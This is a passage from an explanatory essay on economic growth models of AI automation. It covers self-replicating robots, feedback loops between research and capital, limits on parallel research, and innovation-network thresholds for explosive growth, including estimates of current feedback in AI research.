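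Physical resources leave a lot of room for output to grow. Erdil and Besiroglu note that built-up land covers about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times the energy people use. Trammell and Korinek put this energy ratio above five thousand. Rare-earth metals occur throughout the Earth's crust, so their supply is limited mainly by the energy needed to extract them. If output grew by 30 percent a year, and land and energy use grew in proportion, built-up land would fill the habitable area after 16 years, and energy use would equal incoming sunlight after 26 to 32. Resource limits therefore do not rule out a few decades of very fast growth, but a century of it is hard to imagine without large gains in efficiency.

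Erdil and Besiroglu also use a historical rule of thumb to estimate the chance of a new bottleneck. Growth has sped up about thirtyfold since the farming era and has met one new bottleneck, the slowdown in population growth. This suggests a 40 percent chance of another before growth speeds up tenfold. Their final estimate is lower. A rule based on one event supports little confidence either way.

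### Robots that make robots

Growth from machines alone requires only that machines can make more machines, not that they can make everything. Ray and Mookherjee state this as a self-replication condition and illustrate it with a robot industry that combines machinery with tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Even with unlimited machinery, one unit of task work in this industry yields at most two units of robot services. If a robot does a fraction ν of a person's work on those tasks, each unit of robot services can produce at most 2ν new ones. When ν is above 0.5, the industry can do without people. Income per person then grows without limit, provided that some households save enough, and labour's share of income goes to zero. When ν is 0.5 or lower, firms never use robots, growth stops, and labour keeps half of all income.

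Making consumer goods may still require human labour in such an economy. Suppose machines reproduce themselves and grow by 18 percent a year, while making consumer goods takes both capital and labour, with exponents of one third and two thirds. Consumption then grows by a third of 18 percent, or 6 percent a year, and so do wages, since labour's share stays constant. Trammell and Korinek treat this as a technical possibility because it requires the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in consumer goods to be exactly one. With a lower elasticity, the supply of labour would limit consumption however fast machines multiplied.

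Ray and Mookherjee consider an economy where some goods, such as live music and hand-made pottery, need a human by their nature, while machines can make others alone. Income still grows without limit, and the human-made goods become ever more expensive. In the long run, labour's share of income cannot exceed the share of spending on those goods. If buyers switch to cheaper goods as these prices rise, labour's share still falls to zero.

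All these results assume that machines can do physical work. Restrepo states explicitly that computers control machines that carry out the physical jobs, and that "computing power" includes the energy as well. Erdil and Besiroglu's $15,000 AI worker has no body. They mention a price of about $100,000 for an industrial spot-welding robot, and adding one to every AI worker would cut growth in their model from 30 percent to about 7 percent a year, before accounting for wear. Not every job needs a robot, and mass production would lower the price, but a welding robot has a far narrower range of physical skills than a person.

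AI that does only office and laboratory work would not meet the self-replication condition, because people would still have to mine the ore, build the factories and repair the machines. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the automation of cognitive work. In the mildest of its three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. Trammell and Korinek looked for early signs of self-reproducing capital in data up to 2025 on the supply chains for robots and computer equipment, and found little evidence of it.

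## When does the loop between research and capital explode?

In the previous section, technology improved at a fixed rate, however rich the economy became. If machines can also do research, that rate depends on output. Better technology raises output, part of the output becomes new machines, and some of those machines do research that improves technology further. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) presents the standard model of this loop. Growth in the model can explode even while people still do part of the work in both factories and laboratories.

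### Two equations and a condition

Output is Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), with a constant number of workers L. Capital and technology change as follows:

dK/dt = s × Y − δ × K

dA/dt = θ × K^ξ × A^(1−β)

The new exponent ξ (xi) is the percentage by which research effort rises when capital rises by one percent. The constant θ now includes the human researchers, whose number stays fixed. Aghion and colleagues interpret α and ξ as the shares of production and research tasks, respectively, that machines do. This interpretation holds only if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly one. If tasks are complements, growth in their model explodes only once machines do every task.

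Trammell and Korinek give a short way to find the condition for an explosion. Suppose capital stays proportional to output. Then K is proportional to A × K^α, and therefore to A^(1/(1−α)). Dividing the idea equation by A and substituting for K gives

g_A = constant × A^(ξ/(1−α) − β)

This is the one-variable loop from the first section, with x = ξ/(1−α) − β. Growth explodes if x is positive:

ξ/(1−α) > β

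Dividing both sides by β turns this into a statement about loop strength:

loop strength = ξ / ((1−α) × β) > 1

Technology that is one percent better eventually raises capital by 1/(1−α) percent, and this raises research effort by ξ/(1−α) percent. Each further percent of technology makes research β percent harder, so the extra effort supports technology that is ξ/((1−α) × β) percent better. (The first section measured loop strength as 1 + x. The two measures differ in size but pass one at the same point.)

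An explosion violates the assumption this derivation starts from. Capital grows at the rate s × Y/K − δ, which can rise without limit only if output per unit of capital, Y/K, does too. Capital therefore falls further behind output as the explosion approaches. Showing that this lag doesn't stop the explosion requires a proper proof.

### A faulty proof and a shorter one

Aghion and colleagues offered a proof in their chapter. They multiplied the growth rates of capital and technology together and derived a minimum for the growth of technology, but the last step, which combines the powers of A into one, was wrong. The economist Philip Trammell found the mistake and supplied a correct proof. Jones suspected that a simpler one existed and came to see the problem as a good test of AI models. In December 2025 he obtained an elegant proof from OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which he published the following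 month in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones, 2026).

The difficulty is that K and A each appear as a power in their own equation. The proof removes these powers by replacing K with k = K^(1−α) and A with a = A^β. Leaving out wear for the moment, the equations become

dk/dt = c₁ × a^n, with n = 1/β

da/dt = c₂ × k^m, with m = ξ/(1−α)

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. Now a alone drives k, k alone drives a, and m × n is the loop strength.

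Dividing the first equation by the second and integrating shows that k^(m+1) eventually becomes proportional to a^(n+1). (The published proof reaches the same relation by differentiating the second equation.) Substituting for k leaves an equation in a alone:

da/dt = constant × a^η, with η = m(n+1)/(m+1)

The exponent η exceeds one when m(n + 1) > m + 1, which simplifies to m × n > 1. This is the same condition as in the short derivation, so the lag in capital delays the explosion but does not prevent it.

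The equation for a has the same form as the one-variable loop, so a reaches infinity at a finite date if the exponent is above one. Ord's general test for any equation dA/dt = f(A) is whether the integral of 1/f(A) converges. If it does, A reaches infinity at a finite date. The integral converges for A × log(A)² but not for A × log(A), the double-exponential example from the first section.

Depreciation adds the term −(1−α) × δ × k to the first equation. It is therefore proportional to k, while new investment is proportional to a^n. Along the path just described, a^n outgrows k exactly when m × n > 1, so in an exploding economy investment eventually far exceeds depreciation. Depreciation therefore changes when the explosion happens but not the threshold for it.

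In Roodman's loop, depreciation could push a small economy into permanent decline. That doesn't happen in this model because knowledge doesn't wear out. Even if capital shrinks at first, it settles at a positive level and keeps producing ideas. Technology therefore continues to rise until growth takes off, though this may take a very long time.

### How much automation does an explosion need?

The table gives the loop strength for β = 3.1, the estimate for the American economy as a whole. When α is 0.4, people do 60 percent of production tasks.

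| Machines' share of research (ξ) | People do 60% of production | People do 30% | People do 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 1.08 | 6.5 |

With ξ = 0.1 and people still doing 60 percent of production, a one percent improvement in technology leads to a further improvement of only about 0.05 percent. Fully automating research multiplies this by ten, to 0.54 percent, about half of what an explosion needs. An explosion therefore also requires people's share of production to fall below 1/3.1, or 32 percent, which means machines have to take over about 46 percent of the production tasks that people do now.

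When machines do all research, ξ equals λ, and the condition becomes r > 1 − α. The return to research must exceed the share of production that depends on inputs the economy cannot accumulate. The same condition appeared in the second section for ancient farming, where land was the fixed input.

An economy just past the threshold could take centuries to explode. If machines do all research and people do 30 percent of production, x is 0.23. If technology is growing by 1.4 percent a year at that point, it would take at least 300 years to reach infinity. The 46 percent figure therefore marks where growth begins to accelerate, and fast growth within a lifetime would need considerably more automation or an initial burst of research.

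If machines do everything in production, 1 − α is zero and any positive ξ produces an explosion, however fast ideas get harder to find. In The Unjournal's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a public evaluation of the chapter, Trammell said this could have been the chapter's headline result, but the chapter never quite states it. He also judged that none of the mistakes found so far overturned the chapter's central conclusions.

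Natural resources weaken the result only slightly if they always earn 5 percent of income. Machines must then do more than about 16 percent of research for the loop to explode. Trammell and Korinek show that if resources have no good substitute, growth can eventually slow even when machines do all production and research. The slowdown would take time because the resource share of income would first have to rise from 5 percent to about 32 percent. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and no gain in resource efficiency, the share would reach that level once output had grown about sixfold.

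### When machines do only the research

AI might take over research long before it can run factories. Trammell and Korinek study this case, assuming that machines and workers remain complements in production. More machines then add little to output unless technology makes workers more productive, so output is roughly proportional to A × L. Capital in production therefore no longer gives the loop an extra boost. A one percent improvement in technology raises output, capital and research effort by one percent each, which in turn improves technology by r percent, so growth explodes only if r > 1.

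When r is one third, the rounds of this loop add up to 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + ... = 1.5. Automating research therefore raises the long-run growth rate of technology by half, from one third to one half of population growth. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, technology grows by 0.5 percent instead of 0.33 percent. If the population is constant, growth still fades to zero.

These figures probably understate the effect. A here multiplies labour alone, and the second section's value of r for that definition is about 0.48. Long-run growth then nearly doubles, from 0.48 to 0.92 times population growth, but still does not explode.

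The years just after automation would be quite different because investors could invest heavily in research. The previous section's stock of AI chips, equivalent to 10 million people, would match the number of human researchers worldwide today. Trammell and Korinek add that information-processing equipment accounts for less than 2 percent of American output, so it could expand greatly before a shortage of workers to build the chips held it back.

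Suppose research effort jumps a hundredfold, λ is 1, r is one third and the population is constant. Technology that had been growing by 1 percent a year would at first grow at an annual rate of 100 percent. If capital kept pace with output, technology would triple within four years, but by then its growth would have slowed to 11 percent a year, and after twelve years to 4 percent. The burst could still have permanent effects, because some of the new technology might be machines that can do the remaining production work.

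The essay *Will artificial intelligence cause an economic growth explosion?*, on the OECD's AI policy website, also considers only the automation of research, because it regards machines that can replace workers in general as science fiction. It concludes from the β of 3.1 that an explosion is unlikely. This agrees with the calculation above, but we can infer little from it about an economy that also automates production. The essay also cites simulations by Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira in which growth explodes only for very unlikely combinations of parameters. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* objects that their work contains a calculation error and mostly models AI that cannot replace human researchers.

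A different estimate in the same essay, by Klüppel and Knott, puts β slightly below zero and λ at −0.1. These values imply that ideas are not getting harder to find, but that adding researchers slows progress. This may describe how companies have managed their laboratories, but it is hard to accept as a law of automated research, since a laboratory could always leave surplus AI researchers switched off.

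### Limits to parallel work

The burst in the example depends on a hundred times as many researchers making progress a hundred times as fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that growth models have neglected limits on how much research can be done in parallel. Unlike a second identical factory, which doubles the output of goods, a second research team adds nothing if it makes the same discovery as the first. More researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful pieces and combine the results.

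An exponent λ below one does not fully capture the limits on speeding up research by adding researchers. With λ = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in researchers still speeds up progress tenfold, and a millionfold increase speeds it up a thousandfold, so enough researchers can produce any speed. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory that puts more and more engineers to work on its production line. With today's tools, no number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds.

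In the most restrictive models that Trammell and Korinek review, ideas don't get harder to find, but technology's growth rate has a fixed ceiling. Automating research brings the economy to that ceiling sooner but can't raise it. Such a model is hard to reject with historical data because we can estimate only the ratio of λ to β from the data, and both could be close to zero.

A fixed ceiling seems too pessimistic, though, because technology also changes how many researchers can usefully work at once. A good simulator lets engineers test many factory layouts at the same time, and software for coordinating teams of AI agents lets a project use more computing power. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology. In his model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the research inputs or the technology for using them in parallel.

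| How fast parallelization technology improves | Result once AI does the research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research inputs grow | Growth explodes as in models without the limit |
| More slowly than research inputs, but faster than the technological frontier | Growth explodes later |
| Only fast enough to sustain exponential growth | Growth may rise but does not keep accelerating |

A small difference in how the ceiling on growth responds to technology can determine whether growth explodes. Suppose the ceiling is 10 percent a year when AI takes over. If it never moves, growth stays at 10 percent. But if it rises by 0.1 percent for each 1 percent improvement in technology, the one-variable loop applies with x = 0.1, and technology reaches infinity after 100 years.

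Nobody has a good estimate of this parameter. Trammell thinks the past offers little guidance because a shortage of researchers usually held back progress more than the difficulty of coordinating them did. He proposes giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. This would distinguish the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, two effects that are combined in historical data.

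### Machines as a different kind of researcher

All the estimates of λ and β come from human research, and machines might do better on both. A laboratory that doubles its budget today has to hire more people, whose brains exchange information slowly. Trammell and Korinek suggest that an AI laboratory could instead build one larger, well-integrated system, which would raise λ. But the required increase is large. For research alone to be explosive at β = 3.1, λ would have to exceed 3.1, which means that doubling research inputs would make progress more than eight times as fast. In the two-equation model with α = 0.4, λ would have to exceed about 1.9, and doubling inputs would make progress more than 3.6 times as fast.

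AI may also lower β. People need ever longer to learn what earlier generations discovered, and they can combine only a few ideas at a time. An AI system that has absorbed far more of what is known would be less limited in both ways. But ideas may also get harder to find because researchers took the easy ones first, and Aghion and colleagues point out that this would hold AI back just as much. How far AI lowers β therefore depends on how much of the difficulty comes from human researchers' limits and how much from the ideas themselves, and the estimates do not separate the two.

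The argument with the most definite estimate concerns talent. As research has expanded, it has drawn in people of lower average ability, so the effective research workforce has grown less than the headcount suggests. AI developers could avoid this by running many copies of their best system. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Ekerdt and Wu that r would be about three fifths without this decline in ability. If that figure is comparable with the estimate of one third, it would raise the loop strength of fully automated research to 1.0, the threshold, when α = 0.4, even without further automation of production.

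Copies of an AI tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have needed longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to overcome this eventually, because they can alter artificial networks much more freely than brains. AI researchers also start with identical knowledge and can instantly share code and records of experiments, which should greatly increase, one time, how many can work together.

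Some delays would remain even with coordination. Some computations in an experiment can't start until others finish, and additional chips allow more experiments but don't make any single one faster. Research may also depend on information that only everyday economic activity generates, such as what workers learn on the job. Trammell and Korinek note that progress would then be tied to the growth of output, however many highly capable AI researchers were available.

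### Creative destruction

Fast progress can also weaken the incentive to invest in research. A company that develops a better product earns extra profits until a rival's product replaces it, a process economists call creative destruction. Ignoring interest, a product that costs $10 million to develop and earns $1 million a year has to stay on the market for ten years to pay for itself. If rivals began to replace products every five years, companies would stop investing until the interval was back to ten. If each new product raises productivity by 20 percent, a ten-year interval limits growth to about 1.8 percent a year, however many researchers are available.

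According to Trammell and Korinek, many models of this type have no explosion even though they already treat capital as the only input to research. The reward for innovating limits growth in these models, so a larger supply of researchers makes no difference. AI can raise the limit by making innovations cheaper. In the example, halving the cost of development shortens the necessary interval to five years and doubles the maximum growth rate. For growth to keep accelerating, the cost would have to keep falling relative to profits.

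In an appendix to their chapter, Aghion and colleagues even argue that AI could end growth. Each innovation in their model takes two steps. AI finds a new general-purpose technology, and human researchers then invent a product that uses it. Aghion and colleagues conclude that as AI's step becomes instantaneous, the return to human research falls to zero and people stop doing it.

Their equations do not appear to support this conclusion. As the time AI needs approaches zero, the condition that determines human research becomes the one in their basic model without AI. In that model, a product still earns profits until the next one replaces it, and people continue to do research as long as these profits are large enough. Faster AI may therefore reduce human research, but the equations do not imply that it generally falls to zero.

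However, the appendix notes that growth can explode again if machines can also do the second step. It also notes that if speeding up AI's step costs money, nobody will pay for it once the human step is unprofitable, so the process would stop before it ended growth.

Creative destruction also depends on how easily rivals can copy or overtake an innovator, and AI could make this easier or harder. It may help companies imitate each other's products, but Trammell observes that AI researchers, unlike human ones, will presumably not leave a laboratory to found a competitor. The limit that creative destruction imposes comes from incentives, so a government could also relax it by paying for research directly, but no subsidy would shorten an experiment whose steps must happen in order.

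## How do several feedback loops combine?

AI can speed up progress through more than one loop. Better AI programs help engineers design better chips, better chips run more copies of those programs, and a richer economy buys more chips. Each loop may be too weak to keep accelerating by itself. In a 2026 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Davidson and colleagues derive the condition under which the loops together are strong enough to keep accelerating. Their model is an innovation network, a set of research sectors in which progress in one sector makes research in others more productive.

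### Two technologies that improve each other

Let S be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work AI does with a given amount of computing, and let H be the efficiency of hardware, meaning how much computing a dollar buys. If the number of human researchers and the spending on chips stay constant, the two technologies grow at the rates

g_S = constant × H^a × S^(−b)

g_H = constant × S^c × H^(−d)

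The exponents a and c measure spillovers, or how much each technology helps research on the other. The exponents b and d measure diminishing returns, or how much each technology's own advance slows its further progress.

Suppose hardware grows m times as fast as software. Software growth then speeds up if a × m is greater than b, and hardware growth speeds up if c is greater than d × m. Both can happen at once only if some m lies between b/a and c/d, which requires

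a × c > b × d

The pair therefore explodes when the product of the spillovers exceeds the product of the diminishing returns. (If b or d were negative, that technology would explode without any help.)

The exponents depend on how much of the research AI does. Suppose β is 1 in software and 0.2 in hardware, researchers never duplicate each other's work, and AI does 40 percent of the tasks in software research and 10 percent in hardware research. Hardware that is 1 percent better supplies 1 percent more AI labour, which raises effort in software research by 0.4 percent, so a is 0.4. Better software also supplies more AI labour to software research, which offsets 0.4 of software's β of 1, so b is 0.6. By the same reasoning, c and d are both 0.1.

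| | AI does 40% of software research | AI does 60% of software research |
|---|---|---|
| Product of spillovers | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 |
| Product of diminishing returns | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 |
| Result | Growth settles | Growth explodes |

In the right-hand column, neither technology would explode alone. The software loop has a strength of 0.6, and the hardware loop, which has a return of 5, has a strength of 0.5.

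A phase diagram shows how the growth rates of software and hardware change, with software growth on the horizontal axis and hardware growth on the vertical axis. Software growth stays constant along one line, and hardware growth stays constant along another. If human research effort grows by 1 percent a year and AI does 40 percent of software research, the lines cross where software grows by 21 percent a year and hardware by 30 percent. This crossing is a stable balanced growth path, because economies where both rates are lower speed up towards it and economies where both are higher slow down towards it. If AI does 60 percent of software research, the lines spread apart and never cross. Both growth rates keep rising in the region between them, and every path eventually enters that region.

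### The strength of a whole network

With more than two technologies, a table can hold all the links. Each entry gives the percentage by which one technology eventually improves when another improves by one percent, after allowing for diminishing returns. Mathematicians call such a table a matrix. For the exploding example it looks like this:

| | Effect of 1% better software | Effect of 1% better hardware |
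|---|---|---|
| On software | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| On hardware | 0.5% | 0.5% |

A one percent improvement in software leads to further gains of 0.6 percent in software and 0.5 percent in hardware. Those lead to gains of 0.66 and 0.55 percent, and then 0.73 and 0.61 percent. After the first round, each round multiplies both gains by 1.1, so their ratio stays the same. This multiplier is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, and it is the loop strength of the whole network. If AI did only 40 percent of software research, the multiplier would be 0.9 and the gains would shrink each round.

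Davidson and colleagues prove that, in general, the economy has a stable balanced growth path if the largest eigenvalue is below one, while growth reaches infinity at a finite date if it is above one. A sector can contribute to such explosive growth only if its effects feed back into the loop. Research that nobody uses to improve AI, advance other research or raise output may be valuable, but it does not strengthen the loop.

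*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a matrix whose entries measure the immediate effect on the pace of progress, without first dividing by diminishing returns. In the example, its largest eigenvalue is 1.04 instead of 1.1. The largest eigenvalues of the two matrices cross 1 at the same point, so both give the same answer about whether growth explodes, but their values are not comparable.

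### The weight of each kind of work

The full model adds general research, which raises productivity throughout the economy, and the production of goods and services. The amount of AI labour now equals software efficiency times hardware efficiency times spending on computing, and that spending grows with output. All loops therefore pass through AI labour, which lets us add up their strengths. With the calibration of Davidson and colleagues, growth explodes if

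1 × f(software) + 5 × f(hardware) + 0.53 × f(general research) + f(production) > 1

Each f is the share of workers' tasks in that sector that AI takes over. One percent more AI labour raises effort in hardware research by f(hardware) percent. This eventually makes hardware 5 × f(hardware) percent better, which increases AI labour by the same percentage. The weights on hardware and software research are their returns to research, which are 5 and 1 respectively.

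General research has a return of only 0.32, but better technology also leads to more investment in capital. Dividing 0.32 by labour's 60 percent share of income accounts for this extra investment and gives 0.53. Production has a weight of 1 because the same extra investment makes up for the share of income that goes to ordinary capital.

| What AI automates | Weight | Share of tasks needed for an explosion |
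|---|---|---|
| Hardware research alone | 5 | 20% |
| Software research alone | 1 | 100% |
| Production alone | 1 | 100% |
| General research alone | 0.53 | Not possible |
| All four equally | 7.53 | 13% |

Automating 100 percent of software research alone only brings the loop strength to exactly one, the threshold for explosive growth. Software's growth rate then rises with the supply of computing power. If that supply grows exponentially for other reasons, software grows double-exponentially, and even a little automation elsewhere makes its growth explosive.

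The 13 percent threshold is far below the requirement in the previous section, where machines had to do all research and about 46 percent of workers' production tasks. Both results fit the same formula. Without the software and hardware terms, full automation of general research contributes 0.53 and production has to supply the rest. The earlier requirement is higher because that model had no separate research on AI itself. Output could buy more machines, but their price and capability improved no faster than technology in general. If AI affected only general research and production, the uniform threshold would be 65 percent. Adding software research lowers it to 40 percent, and adding hardware research lowers it to 13 percent.

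*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues about their results, says that automating a task in hardware research counts about ten times as much as automating one in final goods production. But the weights give a ratio of five for that comparison. The ratio between hardware research and general research is closer to ten, at 5/0.53, or 9.4.

The column also describes the threshold in terms of money. Growth explodes when each dollar spent on running AI models ultimately returns more than a dollar of output. The money could go toward making products, doing biomedical research or improving AI, since all three belong to the same loop.

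Cunningham and colleagues divide the economic part of the loop more finely. Better AI can improve the methods for building AI directly. It can also raise output, which pays for more training computation and generates more data. Both improve AI without new methods. The extra output can also pay for chips that run experiments and AI researchers. In their model, the strengths of these three channels add up, and growth accelerates if the sum exceeds one.

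Suppose a 1 percent improvement in AI leads to a further 0.7 percent improvement through better methods and also raises output by 0.3 percent, with computing and data growing in proportion to output. If 1 percent more training computation and data improves AI by 0.6 percent, this second channel adds 0.18 percent (0.3 × 0.6). If 1 percent more computing for research eventually improves AI by 0.5 percent, this third channel adds 0.15 percent (0.3 × 0.5). The total is 1.03 percent, just above the threshold of 1 percent, so small channels can take the economy over the threshold.

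Output in these equations can stand for the revenue of a single AI company as well as the output of a whole country. Such a company buys more chips as its products improve, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it obvious that this is already happening. The economic channels could therefore strengthen AI progress well before AI has a visible effect on gross domestic product. However, buying more chips is easier for a company too small to affect chip prices than for a whole economy.

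### Why growth rises slowly and then steeply

Below the threshold, automation raises long-run growth but does not make it accelerate forever. The table assumes that AI automates the same share of tasks in every sector, that human effort grows at the same rate in all of them, and that output initially grows by 2 percent a year.

| Share of tasks automated | Combined loop strength | Long-run output growth |
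|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2% |
| 2% | 0.15 | 2.3% |
| 5% | 0.38 | 3.0% |
| 8% | 0.60 | 4.6% |
| 10% | 0.75 | 7.3% |
| 12% | 0.90 | 18% |
| 13% | 0.98 | about 80% |

Raising automation from 0 to 2 percent adds 0.3 percentage points to growth, while raising it from 10 to 12 percent adds about 11 points. This is because the rounds of the loop together multiply the original effect by 1/(1 − loop strength), which is less than 1.2 at a strength of 0.15 and ten at a strength of 0.9. Growth rises slightly less than this because people, whose number also grows, do fewer of the tasks. In this simplified calculation, growth doubles at about 7 percent automation. Davidson and colleagues put the doubling point at 8 percent, which is more than half of the way to an explosion.

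An economy could therefore automate a good part of the critical share with little change in its growth rate, so modest growth today is weak evidence about how automating a few more percentage points would affect growth.

But these are long-run rates, and the economy approaches them slowly. With 12 percent automation and no initial burst of research, growth would take more than a century to climb from 2 percent even to 9 percent, because only the slow growth of human effort raises it. A steep rise in the table therefore does not imply a sudden change in the growth statistics. Davidson and colleagues warn that an explosion could also take many decades just above the threshold.

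### A sudden automation shock

To estimate how long an explosion might take, Davidson and colleagues simulate an economy in which AI takes over a given share of tasks all at once. They calibrate the simulation to recent trends in AI, which are much faster than general economic growth. According to their column, the computation needed for a given level of performance has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012, and the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022.

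| Automation shock | Combined loop strength | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| All software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | About 6 years |
| 20% in every sector | 1.51 | About 9 years |
| 15% in every sector | 1.13 | About 16 years |

The economy with the strongest loop is not the first to explode, because the date also depends on how fast the links in the loop work. The likely explanation is that full automation of software research puts the most weight on the technology that already improves fastest. In the previous section, an economy just past the threshold needed at least 300 years because technology started from growth of 1.4 percent a year. Software efficiency triples every year, so the loop starts from much faster growth.

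With uniform automation, the date of the explosion is also sensitive to the share of tasks automated. Raising that share from 15 to 20 percent, a difference that would be hard to measure in practice, brings the explosion forward by seven years.

### What the dates depend on

The simulation uses high investment rates, 41 and 25 percent of output, compared with about 20 percent normally in the United States. A lower rate would delay the explosion but not change the threshold, because it changes the constants in the equations and not the exponents. If every link in the loop worked half as fast, the explosion would take twelve years instead of six.

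The simulation also keeps saving rates constant. People who expect to be much richer soon may see little reason to save, although high returns could also lead them to save more. To change the threshold, the saving rate would have to keep falling as output grew. If it fell by 0.2 percent for every 1 percent of extra output, the combined strength in the six-year case would drop only from 1.33 to 1.30, because little of the loop in that case passes through output. Davidson and colleagues cite Trammell and Korinek to support the view that falling saving would not prevent an explosion. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that their model of AI automation supports much larger investments, so constant saving may even be the cautious assumption.

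Physical limits on building chips and power stations may matter more than the willingness to save. If the stock of AI computing power only kept doubling every seven months, it would still grow more than a thousandfold in six years. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge such limits, but in their equations investment becomes computing power with no shortage of sites, electricity or factory equipment.

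The dates are hard to read as forecasts because the simulation automates work in a single jump. The six years start when AI can do all software research, and the simulation does not estimate when that will be. Automation would probably arrive over several years, so some of the acceleration would come before full automation, and the later stages would start from better software and more chips. AI would also be unlikely to stay at 5 percent of all other work while software improved without limit. Gradual automation could therefore make the explosion later if we count from the first tasks AI takes over, and sooner if we count from the last.

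A jump also applies the research equation far outside past experience, because full automation could multiply the number of software researchers many times over. The model leaves out the limits to parallel work described in the previous section. In Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, but these limits could delay it beyond the simulated dates.

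All the weights in the condition depend on an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks. With that elasticity, AI that does 15 percent of the work keeps its full effect however abundant it becomes. If tasks are complements, the work that people still do becomes a bottleneck and the loop weakens as it runs. Davidson and colleagues regard such bottlenecks as important, and show in an extension that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The 13 percent threshold is therefore the share that would be enough without bottlenecks.

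### Loops that take time

In the equations, each improvement affects research immediately. Ord shows why this matters by following the generation time, the time one round of the loop takes. To reach infinity at a finite date, an economy has to complete infinitely many rounds before that date, so the generation time must shrink towards zero fast enough. In an early example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. Working twice as fast, they need one year for the next doubling, then half a year, and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years. If every round took at least a month, at most 48 rounds would fit into those four years, and speed would still be finite at the end.

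Ord estimates that the generation time ranges from seconds for changes to the program that directs an AI model's work, to months for better training methods, to decades for a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the loop within AI research.

Delays in the hardware loop are a serious problem for the six-year result. Full automation of software research contributes exactly the threshold value of 1.0 to the combined strength of 1.33. The other 0.33 comes from 5 percent automation in other sectors, including 0.25 from hardware research. A new chip design has to be tested, manufactured and installed before it can help to design the next one. If this takes two years, the hardware loop completes only three rounds in six years.

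The delay would affect the mathematical classification of the growth more than the speed of progress. With software research at the threshold and computing power still growing, software improves double-exponentially even without the slower loops. Over a few years, that could be about as dramatic as an explosion. The difference may be greater for output, because people still do 95 percent of production in this scenario.

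Ord also points out that the model covers efficiency but not intelligence, because it treats better software as more AI labour. Its AI researchers become more numerous but no more capable. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because AI could also make its successors more intelligent. That would strengthen the loop if more capable researchers found ideas that extra copies of today's systems would miss.

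### How large is hardware's return?

The 13 percent threshold depends mostly on hardware's weight of 5, which accounts for two thirds of the total. That weight comes from Bloom and colleagues' data on computer chips. The American Economic Association's *A dearth of ideas* (2020) explains that Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, amounts to constant growth of 35 percent a year. Research effort grew by about 7 percent a year, and dividing 35 by 7 gives the weight of 5.

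Flamm, in *Measuring Moore's Law*, describes a self-reinforcing process in which cheaper computers made it cheaper to model and engineer the next generation of chips. This is historical evidence that the hardware loop exists, but it also suggests that the return of 5 is too high, because part of the research effort came from computers, whose power grew much faster than research budgets.

Suppose computers did a tenth of the research, and the computing that a research dollar bought grew by 35 percent a year. Total research effort would then have grown by 10.5 percent a year instead of 7, and the return would fall to 3.3. If instead half of the progress came from advances in other fields, the return would be 2.5, as the second section calculated. Those advances would still be part of the network, in a link from general research to hardware. That link's contribution depends on how quickly AI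 could speed up physics and materials science.

Transistor density is also an imperfect measure of computing per dollar, which is what matters for AI. The slowdown in microprocessor performance since the early 2000s suggests that the two can grow at different rates, though gains in AI chips have lasted longer. The next table shows how the results change with hardware's return.

| Return to hardware research | Uniform automation needed | Strength with all software research and 5% elsewhere |
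|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 1.33 |
| 3.3 | 17% | 1.24 |
| 2.5 | 20% | 1.20 |
| 1 | 28% | 1.13 |

With a return of 1, AI has to take over more than twice as many tasks before uniform automation leads to an explosion. Full software automation stays above the threshold in every row, but the explosion comes later when the margin is smaller.

That case depends on the return to software research instead. An explosion requires a software return above 0.67 if the hardware return is 5, and above 0.80 if it is 2.5. If the true software return is modestly below the assumed value of 1, growth could therefore eventually settle instead of reaching a singularity within six years.

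## How strong is the feedback in AI research now?

The six-year explosion in the previous section begins once AI does all software research, and it requires a return to that research close to 1. AI does not yet do all the software research at AI companies, but it already helps their staff improve AI. Cunningham and colleagues combine the available data to estimate the strength of this feedback loop. They conclude that the loop is getting stronger but is still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without growth in outside inputs such as researchers or computing power.

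### From better algorithms to more research

Cunningham and colleagues draw AI development as a graph, with an arrow from each input to what it helps produce. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage by which the output rises when the input rises by one percent. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. As in the previous section, the strengths of loops that run through the same technology add up.

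In the basic graph, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and research improves the algorithms. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when training an equally capable model takes half as much computing power. Let c be the percentage by which capability rises when A rises by one percent, and u the percentage by which research effort rises when capability rises by one percent.

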